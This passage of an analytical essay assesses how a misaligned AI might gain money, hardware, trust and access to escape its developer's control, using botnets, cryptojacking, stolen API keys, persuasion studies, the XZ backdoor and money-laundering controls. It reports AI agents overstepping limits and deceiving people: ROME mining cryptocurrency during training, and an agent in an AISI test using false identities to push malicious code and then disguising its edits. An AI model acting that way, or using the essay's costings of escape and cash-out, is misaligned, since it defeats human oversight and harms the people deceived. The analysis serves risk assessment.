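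By the end of February 2017, the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai could infect it again. Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers soon after the November attack, and infections on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that Telefónica had acted too. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, but other criminals kept using variants of the program.

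Recent botnets are larger. In March 2026, American authorities seized the domains and servers of four that had together infected more than three million devices. Their operators sold access to other criminals, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, after about six months of attacks, Canadian police arrested a man they suspected of running one of the four, Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026) had publicly named him in February. A botnet can keep working after losing thousands of devices, but it depends on a few control servers and the people who run them.

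### Why cameras and routers make poor hosts for a large model

To run itself on hijacked devices, an AI would need enough memory to hold its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. Leading companies don't publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory per copy, plus some more for the text it is working on.

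| Device | Memory available | Devices needed to hold one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Home router or camera | 128 megabytes (assumed) | about 7,800 |
| Gaming PC with a good graphics card | 24 gigabytes | 42 |
| Nvidia H200, a chip made for AI | 141 gigabytes | 8 |

On these assumptions, Mirai at its peak had enough memory for about 77 copies. But the devices would have to work together on every token. A large model processes text in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose there are 60 layers, and the devices holding each layer must exchange results twice over home internet connections, taking a tenth of a second each time. The model would need 12 seconds to produce one token, and 3 hours and 20 minutes to produce a page or two. Chips in a single server exchange results thousands of times faster.

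Many of Mirai's devices also seemed to have slow connections. Most sent less than 250 bytes a second while searching for other devices to infect, though Antonakakis and colleagues warn that this rate understates the devices' capacity.

Reliability is just as serious a problem. If each device stays online for a week on average, a group of 7,800 loses one about every 77 seconds, and the model can't finish its calculation without the piece that device held. The AI could keep spare copies of every piece, but it would need several times as many devices and would have to replace lost ones constantly.

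Hijacked gaming PCs would do much better. At the same failure rate, a group of 42 would lose a machine only about every four hours. If each PC passed its results to the next in a twentieth of a second, the model would produce a token in about two seconds, and it could work on many texts at once. An AI could also run a much smaller model on a single ordinary laptop. That model might be able to write simple scam messages, but it would be weaker than the AI and not a copy of it.

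### Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines

Hijacked machines don't need to work together so closely to mine cryptocurrency. Computers compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Miners usually join a pool, which divides the puzzle among them and shares the reward according to how much work each did. A slow machine still earns a little, and if one disconnects, the thief loses only its share.

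Cryptojacking is using someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which 1.2 million were miners or programs that supported them. A miner has to send the mining pool the account to be paid, so the researchers could extract the account from the malware and look up its payments. They grouped programs that shared accounts or infrastructure into campaigns.

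Researchers found payments to 2,235 campaigns that used stolen computing power to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. The campaigns earned about 741,000 coins, or 4.4% of all the Monero in circulation. The coins were worth roughly $58 million, valued mostly at the prices on the days of payment, though nobody knows when the criminals sold them.

Ten campaigns made $38 million of this, and the largest made about $20 million in three years. The other 2,225 averaged about $9,000 each. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 coins, but the figure is 90% (2,013 of 2,235) according to their breakdown by earnings. At their average exchange rate of $54 per coin, 100 coins were worth $5,400.

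Beginners could start with very little knowledge. Underground forums sold ready-made cryptocurrency miners for an average of $35, and some sellers offered complete packages that included maintenance. A business this easy to enter would be expected to have low earnings, and most campaigns did earn very little.

The campaigns that earned the most coins mostly started early and had technical skill. Of the 15 campaigns that earned more than 10,000 coins, seven began in 2014 and none began after 2016, although nearly half of all campaigns started in 2018. Four of the 15 disguised their connections to mining pools to get around blacklists, which almost none of the smallest campaigns did. The dollar value of the coins also depended on luck with prices. One campaign's 32,886 coins were worth about $53,000 when the pools paid them out, while another's 22,520 were worth about $5 million.

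Fewer than four in ten campaigns were active for a year or more, though eight of the 15 largest kept going for four years. Many stopped earning when Monero's developers changed its puzzle to keep out specialised mining chips. Criminals then had to update every hijacked machine or receive nothing. Only 27.6% of campaigns were still active after the change in April 2018, 10.7% after the one in October, and 3.5% after the one in March 2019. The last figure may be too low, because the data end a month later and some criminals may have been slow to update.

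An AI would probably be better than the average criminal at updating mining software to keep up with Monero's changes, because the changes were public and AI agents are good at updating software. Many of the campaigns seem to have failed for lack of this repeated maintenance, which is different from situated knowledge.

Detection did less damage to mining campaigns. Some pools refused to ban criminals. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the largest campaign to the main pools, and one pool banned two of the campaign's accounts in October 2018. The campaign moved to another pool, but its income fell considerably after the ban and the puzzle change that month. The two accounts had received about 1,650 coins from machines at some 13,450 internet addresses, roughly an eighth of a coin per address.

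### Hijacked cloud accounts

Companies that rent computers from cloud providers are a more attractive target, because the machines have fast connections and are rarely switched off. Thieves who break in often install cryptocurrency miners and leave the customer with the bill. ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* describes an early Google report on such break-ins. Google's analysts concluded that the thieves were scanning ranges of addresses rather than looking for particular customers. The thieves broke into one poorly protected machine less than 30 minutes after its owner started it.

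Thieves were still using generic methods in 2025. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), they installed software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero within about 48 hours after a flaw was announced in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. Anyone could read the announcement, so the thieves needed only general knowledge, but they had to act before customers installed the fix. An AI could react within minutes, but so could other criminals using AI and defenders using automatic protection.

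The ways thieves break in also change. In the cases Google Cloud analysed, weak or missing passwords accounted for 47.1% of break-ins in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, while the share from flaws in other companies' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google Cloud thinks its own stronger default protections may have pushed thieves towards software flaws. That explanation reflects well on the company, and the data cover only some of its customers. But if it is right, thieves switched to another generic method within months of defenders closing one off.

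More skilled intruders often want data rather than computing power. Google's incident response teams investigated major break-ins at cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025, and found that the intruders were after data in 73% of cases. They hijacked cloud infrastructure in only 5% of cases, and used it to support further attacks. Data theft can also stay hidden longer than theft of computing power, because copying files may add little to the victim's bill. One group with links to Iran kept its access to a victim's systems for more than two years.

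Cryptocurrency miners can make money from whatever ordinary processors they find. To run a large model, an AI would need an account with access to accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Cloud providers limit how many accelerators each customer can rent, and often set this quota at zero until the customer asks for more. A thief who breaks into a typical small firm's account therefore can't start eight H200 accelerators, even if the firm could pay for them. An AI could look for a customer with a large quota, but it would need situated knowledge of which firms have one and how closely they watch it, unless it could try many accounts and see what each allows. An AI agent that already has access to accelerators could misuse those, as an agent called ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency during its own training.

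### The key stolen from METR

A thief can also use an AI company's model without getting any hardware. Software usually connects to these models with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to charge. The AI-testing organisation METR (2026) reported that someone stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

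The thief seems to have known little about METR. One of its researchers had built a web page for managing AI agents, using code written largely by an AI. An error turned off the login, which left the page open to the public for several days. METR suspects that the thief was searching new websites for exposed keys and found the page. The thief then asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent revealed it.

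METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed for so long. It often runs large tests, so heavy use was normal, and its staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that those limits had blocked. The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived. At the time, this kind of key couldn't be given a spending limit, and METR added spending alerts only afterwards. A limit of $1,000 a day would have reduced the loss from $600,000 to $21,000.

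METR's staff eventually realised that none of their tests could explain the extra use. They traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced every key on it. As far as they could tell, the thief had taken nothing else.

Other victims lose money faster. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that a team of three developers in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026, a thief ran up about $82,000 in charges on their key in two days. A small customer can hardly overlook such a large increase, so a theft like this is unlikely to continue for three weeks. Some AI companies detect stolen accounts themselves, log the users out and remove their payment cards, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

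The best victim for a thief is therefore one like METR, with high normal use and nobody watching the cost. The thief probably didn't know this about METR in advance. Someone who collects exposed keys from many developers can try them all and keep using the ones that nobody cancels, much as Herley's fraudster lets gullible people identify themselves. The theft from METR may have been unusually successful, since thefts don't make the news when the key is cancelled after an hour.

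A more determined attack on METR in May failed. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. METR took nearly all its public services offline after someone warned it that it was being targeted by criminals who might want access to leading models. The attackers had tried a database connection with a serious flaw, but there is no sign that they found it. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR has since hired a head of security and started monitoring its keys for unusual use, so a thief who tried the March method again would probably have less time before being noticed.

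### Access to a model is not control of hardware

An AI could use a stolen key to earn money. If each freelance job cost $150 to complete, $600,000 in credits would pay for 4,000 jobs. At the 41.3% acceptance rate and $200 price used earlier, clients would pay about $330,000, and the AI would keep all of it. But to use up the credits before anyone cancelled the key, it would need enough clients and freelance accounts to do 190 jobs a day.

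But the AI wouldn't control the computers that did the work. When someone uses a key, the AI company runs its own model on its own chips and sends back the answer. The company can record the requests, refuse them, or cancel the key, which stops all the work at once. If the misaligned AI is one the company sells, it could use the key to run more copies of itself, but they would be on the company's chips with the others, and the company could shut them all down together. If the company hasn't released the misaligned AI, the key gives it access only to other models.

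To escape its developer's control, the AI would need a copy of its weights and suitable hardware that nobody was about to switch off. The weights of a leading model are among its developer's most closely guarded files. They are also large, and the 1,000 gigabytes in the example above would take about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. To run them, the AI would need at least eight H200s in one server, or the equivalent.

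Renting such a server is not very expensive. If each chip cost $4 an hour, eight would cost $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year. The table shows how long the proceeds of these thefts would cover that bill.

| Theft | Proceeds | Rental of one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten mining campaigns | less than $5,400 each | about a week at most |
| Click fraud by Mirai's authors | $180,000 | about 8 months |
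| METR's key | $600,000 in credits | 2 years, if the thief could exchange credits for cash |
| The largest mining campaign | $20 million | 71 years |

The most successful mining campaign could have paid for about 24 such servers throughout its three years. A typical campaign couldn't have paid for even one for more than a week. An AI with enough money could rent a server openly instead of stealing computing power, if it could convert its cryptocurrency into an accepted form of payment and pass any identity checks. One server is very little compared with what a leading AI company uses. It could handle many conversations at once, but it couldn't train a better model of similar size in any reasonable time.

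An AI that relied on stolen accounts would have to keep stealing them. To always have one, it would need about 17 a year if each lasted three weeks, as METR's key did, or 183 if each lasted two days. Even if each theft had a 91% chance of success, as in the earlier calculation with weak defences, the AI would have about a 20% chance of succeeding 17 times in a row and practically no chance of 183.

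An AI whose only copy outside its developer's control ran on a stolen account would lose that copy as soon as the owner shut the account down. The thief who took METR's key, by contrast, could look for another key after losing that one. Holding several accounts would protect the AI against losing any one of them, but not against an investigation that led back to it.

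## Gaining trust and access

An AI may not need to steal if it can win people's trust, because they may give it money, accounts or the use of their computers. But people use "trust" to mean very different things. Someone who gives a pound to charity after a ten-minute chat trusts the fundraiser a little. A firm that hires the fundraiser trusts him enough to give him a laptop, a salary and its internal documents. It trusts him with its money if it later lets him make payments without anyone's approval.

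This section divides trust and access into persuasion, membership and authority. An AI seems to need almost no situated knowledge to persuade a stranger once, some to join an organisation, and a lot more to gain authority over something valuable.

### Persuading a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were unusually good at changing minds, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the three experiments about politics, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

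Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each expert group won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Some later returned for two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
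|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them, and groups that made more claims changed more minds. The AI was therefore winning with general knowledge, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

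In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6p per person relative to the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3p.

These results are strong evidence about short conversations with willing listeners, but weaker evidence about anything bigger, because participants were paid to take part and were giving away pennies they had just received. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading matters little if an AI only needs someone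 to click, pay or reply today, but it would have to keep talking to anyone whose loyal support it needed next year.

The AI's lead in persuasion is also recent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of AI-written articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

### Does it help to know the listener?

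Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary how much the AI knew about each person, but the same general approach worked on nearly every group they examined. They divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and politics, and the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether personal information made AI models more persuasive in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Some of the 19 models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

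The main evidence on the other side is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% relative to a human debater without such information, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters did slightly worse with the information than without it, but that could also have been chance.

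Wrong guesses about a person can make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people donation appeals tailored to their age, gender, politics and religiosity, appeals tailored to someone else, and generic ones. Well-targeted appeals did better in one of their two experiments, and badly targeted ones did worse in the other. An AI that knows nothing about someone may therefore do better to write a generic message than to guess.

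It isn't settled whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study, among those it reviewed, that had explicitly used personalisation. But the 2025 experiments were far larger than the GPT-4 debates, and they suggest that personal information adds little to persuasion in a short argument about politics. An AI can also easily learn someone's age and party by asking, as romance scammers do. None of these studies tested whether an AI could talk an accountant into making an unusual payment, where knowing how the firm works would presumably matter more.

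### Getting hired under a false name

North Korea's remote IT workers are in a similar position to an AI looking for a job. They have technical skills, but they can't show up in person or use their real identities, because sanctions would stop American firms from hiring them. Thousands have tried to get remote jobs anyway, many with help from people in the United States.

One of those helpers, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona. Employers sent computers there, believing that their new employee lived at that address, and the workers operated them from abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the workers used 68 stolen identities and got jobs at 309 American firms, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. A second operation used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at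 more than 100 firms between about 2021 and October 2024 and made over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026).

Both schemes made roughly $50,000 per firm. Chapman's $17 million would pay for one of the eight-chip servers in the earlier example for about 60 years. The whole programme is much larger. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports a United Nations panel's 2024 estimate that about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. That is $62,500 to $150,000 per worker, which is believable for skilled programmers, some of whom may hold several jobs.

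Getting hired didn't seem to take much knowledge of each employer. The workers in Chapman's case kept a list of vacancies at companies they particularly wanted to join, but they could hardly have studied all 309 firms in depth. A rejected applicant loses little and can apply elsewhere. The method worked less well on more careful employers, and attempts to get jobs at two US government agencies generally failed.

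The workers did need people in the United States they could rely on. In the second operation, Kejia Wang supervised at least five other helpers, who hosted hundreds of company computers in their homes. He and five others received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the money. Wang had travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and the people he met included a former classmate he knew was North Korean. An AI would have no such personal contacts. It might find helpers by advertising, but it would have to judge from a distance who would do the work and keep quiet.

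The helpers also made the schemes vulnerable. Neither the IRS nor the Justice Department explains what first drew investigators' attention, but both describe searches of the places where the laptops were kept. Agents took more than 90 from Chapman's home in October 2023, along with notes matching each one to a company and a false identity. A year later, they recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices from eight locations in the second case. Jobs at different firms aren't independent attempts if searching one house can end dozens of them at once, and knowing more about the employers wouldn't have prevented that.

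Once a firm hires someone, it supplies the situated knowledge itself. A new employee learns who approves payments, where the files are and which rules people ignore. Between January and April 2024, someone working with the second operation took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that makes equipment using AI. Lee expected firms like this to keep their knowledge from a rogue AI, but this one failed to keep some of it from a remote worker using a false name. This weakens Lee's argument but doesn't refute it, because stolen files don't enable anyone to build the equipment.

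The access that comes with a job can also be worth more than the salary. Nichols, a journalist, reported that UN monitors were examining 11 cryptocurrency thefts from 2024, worth $54.7 million. The monitors thought many of the thefts might have been possible because small companies had unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers. The thefts averaged about $5 million each, as much as the second operation earned from more than 100 employers in over three years.

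An AI that got a job would also have to be able to do it. North Korea sends highly skilled people, whereas the models in Hong's test weren't good enough for Epoch AI. This lack of skill may not last long, and it has little to do with situated knowledge.

### Two years to become a maintainer

Ordinary members of an organisation can do only limited damage if somebody checks their work. The XZ Utils case shows how much effort one attacker spent on getting past such a check.

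XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. An unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement in October 2021 and then several more. By April 2022, Collin had accepted four of them.

Messages under other names then appeared on the project's mailing list, complaining about slow progress. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. One complainer told him to be aware of his limits and suggested that he hand over part of the project. The attacker had probably invented many of these people, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. At the end of June, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

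By December 2022, 14 months after first contributing to XZ, Jia Tan was adding changes to it directly. Co-maintainers could do this without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, after another 14 months of apparently useful work, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines without logging in.

The XZ backdoor lasted about a month. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* describes how Andres Freund, a database developer and not a security analyst, discovered it when he traced slow response times on his system to XZ. The backdoor had already reached some test versions of Linux, but he seems to have found it before anyone could use it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

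The attacker needed to understand one tired volunteer, the habits of his project, and the way certain versions of Linux combined XZ with their remote-login software. An AI could have learned much of this from public mailing lists and code. But Collin and Jia Tan also worked together in private, and the attacker could not have learned from any archive how Collin was likely to respond.

Even after two years, the attacker didn't know enough. The new code caused errors in software tests at Red Hat, a Linux company, and Jia Tan had to release a disguised fix. In the same weeks, a developer proposed an unrelated change that would apparently have defeated the backdoor, which may have forced the attacker to hurry. And nobody could have learned beforehand, by reading, that Freund would investigate a small delay.

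Discovery did far more damage at this step than it would in a job application, because it wiped out 28 months of work. An AI could reduce that loss by contributing to many projects at once, and AI agents are good at useful programming. But maintainers who discovered one false colleague would have reason to look again at others who had behaved similarly. We also know only about the attempts that somebody noticed, so a single famous failure doesn't tell us how often patient attackers succeed.

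### An agent that tried it in days

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a public project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a difficult hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

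In the worst case, the agent proposed malicious code to the maintainers of a real open-source project. It researched the people in charge, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

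The agent's approach clearly resembles the XZ attack, but it left out most of what made that attack work. Collin was under pressure to promote somebody who had already helped him for months, while this maintainer was under pressure to accept code from strangers. Using false identities is a generic strategy that needs little knowledge of the target, and it wasn't enough here.

AISI thought that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding, so we can't conclude that maintainers are safe. After the refusal, the agent was still considering another attempt. AISI ended the exercise after its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems.

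The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI doesn't know how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent that thinks the maintainer is part of a game has less reason to be patient or careful, so this attempt may understate what the same model could do if it tried to be convincing.

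### Could an AI manage people?

Fodor doubts that an AI would have the social skill to manipulate and manage large numbers of people. He points out that people learn such skills through years of dealing with one another, and that many intelligent people never learn them well. He doesn't see how anyone would train an AI in them. Leaders such as Napoleon also relied on personal presence, which is hard to convey by text or video. An AI that used a human front man would depend on that person.

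Persuasion experiments show that models have learned to persuade strangers better than experienced canvassers do, without spending years around people. Models can also be trained specifically to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a system that predicted which reply would change someone's mind most. When they used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn, openly available models became 2.32 points more persuasive.

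Managing people is a different skill, and there is much less evidence that AIs have it. A manager has to keep people working for months, notice when they are lying, and deal with their quarrels. Anthropic's shopkeeping AI, Claudius, struggled even with friendly customers. The largest effect in the persuasion experiments had mostly disappeared within a year, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it. An AI could at least hold those conversations, since it can talk to thousands of people at once.

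For the early steps, though, an AI wouldn't need a following like Napoleon's. North Korea's schemes used a handful of American helpers who worked for money, and a business that pays on time can get a good deal done by people who feel no loyalty to it. Fodor's point about front men is stronger. The North Korean workers depended on Chapman and Wang, whose arrests were disastrous for their schemes, and an AI that hired similar helpers would be just as vulnerable.

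### Access that an owner hands over

An AI may get authority without deceiving anybody, because the person who deploys it wants it to have it. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they could reach the maintainer without breaking out of anything. A researcher had given the METR key to the agent that revealed it. Anthropic put Claudius in charge of a shop.

Owners also give an AI the situated knowledge it needs. A firm that wants an AI to chase late payments has to tell it which customers owe money, connect it to the accounts and explain who approves what. Jia Tan worked for 14 months to get permission to change one program without approval, while a firm can give an AI similar permission in an afternoon. Firms have good reason to do this, because an AI saves less time if a person must approve every step.

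This kind of access makes premise 2 much easier to satisfy, because a misaligned AI could start with knowledge and permissions that an outsider would have to work for. It would only need to do its job well enough for the owner to keep using it. But the owner knows which AI has access and can withdraw its permissions at any time, so the AI would lose far more by being caught than an outsider loses by being rejected, since the outsider can apply to another firm.

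## Identity checks and money-laundering controls

Freelance earnings, salaries and the proceeds of fraud mostly have to pass through accounts in somebody's name. A firm can let an AI use its bank account, but an AI without a cooperative owner can't open one, because banks have to verify who their customers are through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Banks also have anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which are rules and monitoring meant to detect and stop the movement of criminal money.

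### Following one payment

Suppose a small translation company opened a bank account last month. Today it receives $80,000 from a manufacturer it has never worked for, and it asks the bank to send $75,000 abroad the same afternoon.

Banks first check a customer before any money arrives. According to Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), American banks at that time asked a new customer for a government-issued ID, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch. Most also consulted a shared database of disputed transactions and bounced cheques. Many banks now accept a photo of the document and a video of the customer's face instead of a visit. These checks show whether the applicant exists and matches the documents, but not who will use the account later. Someone with a clean record can pass them all under her own name and then let a stranger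 use the account.

Once the account is open, software compares each payment with fixed rules and with the customer's past behaviour. It can flag that $80,000 is a lot for a new translation company and that nearly all of it is leaving at once, but it can't determine what the payment was for. It also usually covers accounts at only one bank, so it can't detect that the manufacturer thinks it has paid a different supplier.

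If a payment looks unusual, the software raises an alert and an employee reviews it. She can look through the account's history and ask the company for a contract or an invoice. A dishonest company can't simply answer from its files as an honest one would, so it has to invent an answer that fits everything the bank already knows.

If the reviewer is still suspicious, the bank reports the payment to a government agency, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The law generally forbids the bank to tell the customer. The report doesn't stop the payment, and investigators may not act on it for months, if at all. An AI learning by trial and error would therefore see its payment go through, conclude that the method worked, and repeat it while the reports accumulated.

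The last stage is a freeze, in which the bank holds the money or closes the account, either on its own initiative or because the police ask it to after a victim complains. If the $75,000 has already left the account, a freeze won't recover it.

### Why most alerts are false

Companies that sell monitoring software often claim that more than 90% of banks' alerts are false. They have an interest in making banks' existing systems look bad, but a short calculation shows that the claim is believable. Let c be the share of payments that are criminal, h the share of criminal payments that the software flags, and f the share of lawful payments that it flags:

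share of alerts that are real = ch / (ch + (1 − c)f)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is criminal, and the software flags 80% of criminal payments and 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million payments, it correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 9,990, so 93% of its alerts are false.

The false alerts take up a lot of reviewers' time, but a criminal payment in this example still has an 80% chance of raising an alert. Even if reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the real alerts, they would catch 40% of criminal payments.

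False alerts are also a danger to an AI that earns its money lawfully. If each payment had an independent 1% chance of raising an alert, the AI would have a 63% chance of at least one alert in its first 100 payments. An ordinary freelancer would clear up the matter with a phone call, but an AI using somebody else's name would have to get that person to call or hope that the bank accepted written answers.

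### What a stolen password is worth

Cash-out means turning stolen data, credentials or balances into money the thief can spend. Florêncio and Herley argue that this is far harder than stealing a password. They start from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Many banks refund everything.

Banks could not afford this promise to refund stolen money if a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without a trace. Any customer could send her savings to another account she controlled, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse such transfers, or at least work out who was behind them. They cite five thefts from small organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs described. Banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen,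 although Regulation E doesn't protect businesses.

Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on. Many mules believe they have a real job handling payments for a foreign company. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send a mule $9,000. The mule keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the thief's $8,100 ultimately comes from the mule rather than the victim.

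Mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords. One botnet collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received a single transfer. The botnet would therefore have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password. Florêncio and Herley also cite a Cisco estimate that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that mules could handle.

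The scarcity would explain why thieves offer passwords so cheaply. One set of stolen credentials with a face value of $10 million was advertised for $500. If a password sells for 5% of the balance it unlocks, the person who empties the account keeps the other 95%, presumably because emptying it is the difficult part. These prices are weak evidence, since Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had published a record of a single completed sale. The argument about refunds is stronger because it doesn't depend on criminals' advertisements.

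Many small thefts don't solve the problem. To take $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, a thief would need every one of a thousand victims to miss the transfer. He has an even chance of this only if each transfer has less than a 0.07% chance of detection:

(1 − p)^1000 > 0.5, so p < 0.0007

An AI that relied on mules would need a steady supply of them. The eight-chip server in the section on stolen computing power costs about $280,000 a year to rent, or about 35 successful transfers of $8,100. Recruiting 35 people would require little knowledge of each one, because the same offer of an easy job from home can be made to all of them, and AI models are already good at persuading strangers. But each recruit would also be a witness with a large debt and a reason to go to the police.

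Florêncio and Herley wrote about American consumers' bank accounts before most people had heard of cryptocurrency, and their argument applies only to transfers the victim didn't make. A password thief needs a mule to make an irreversible payment, but the victim of a romance-baiting scam makes that payment herself, possibly in cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. Regulation E generally doesn't cover her, because she authorised the transfer. An AI that can persuade people may therefore find it easier to cash out than one that can only steal passwords.

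### How much criminal money the authorities take

The usual way to judge these controls is to compare the money authorities seize with the total that criminals make. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), written for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the best-known global estimate. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) surveyed the national offices that recover criminal assets, and Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) compared recoveries with the cost of the rules. The most recent European figures come from a government working paper described in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* (January 2026).

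| Area and period | Criminal money per year | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2009 | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | probably about 0.2% seized or frozen |
| World, as estimated in 2020 | $3 trillion | about 0.1% intercepted |
| European Union, 2010–2014 | €110 billion | 2.2% seized or frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| European Union, as reported in 2026 | at least €139 billion | less than 2% confiscated |

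Much of the tenfold gap between the European and global seizure rates comes from what each study counted as criminal money. Europol counted income from illicit markets, estimated at 0.9% of the EU's GDP. Pietschmann and Walker counted all criminal proceeds, which they put at 3.6% of the world's GDP. If that share also applied to the EU, the European seizure rate would fall from about 2% to 0.5%.

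Both halves of the calculation are uncertain. Europol extrapolated to the whole EU from figures supplied by 21 offices. It warned that some widely quoted totals for criminal income are "mythical numbers" with unclear methods. Pol likewise says that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive. He estimates, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), that the rules cost businesses more than $300 billion a year to recover about $3 billion from criminals.

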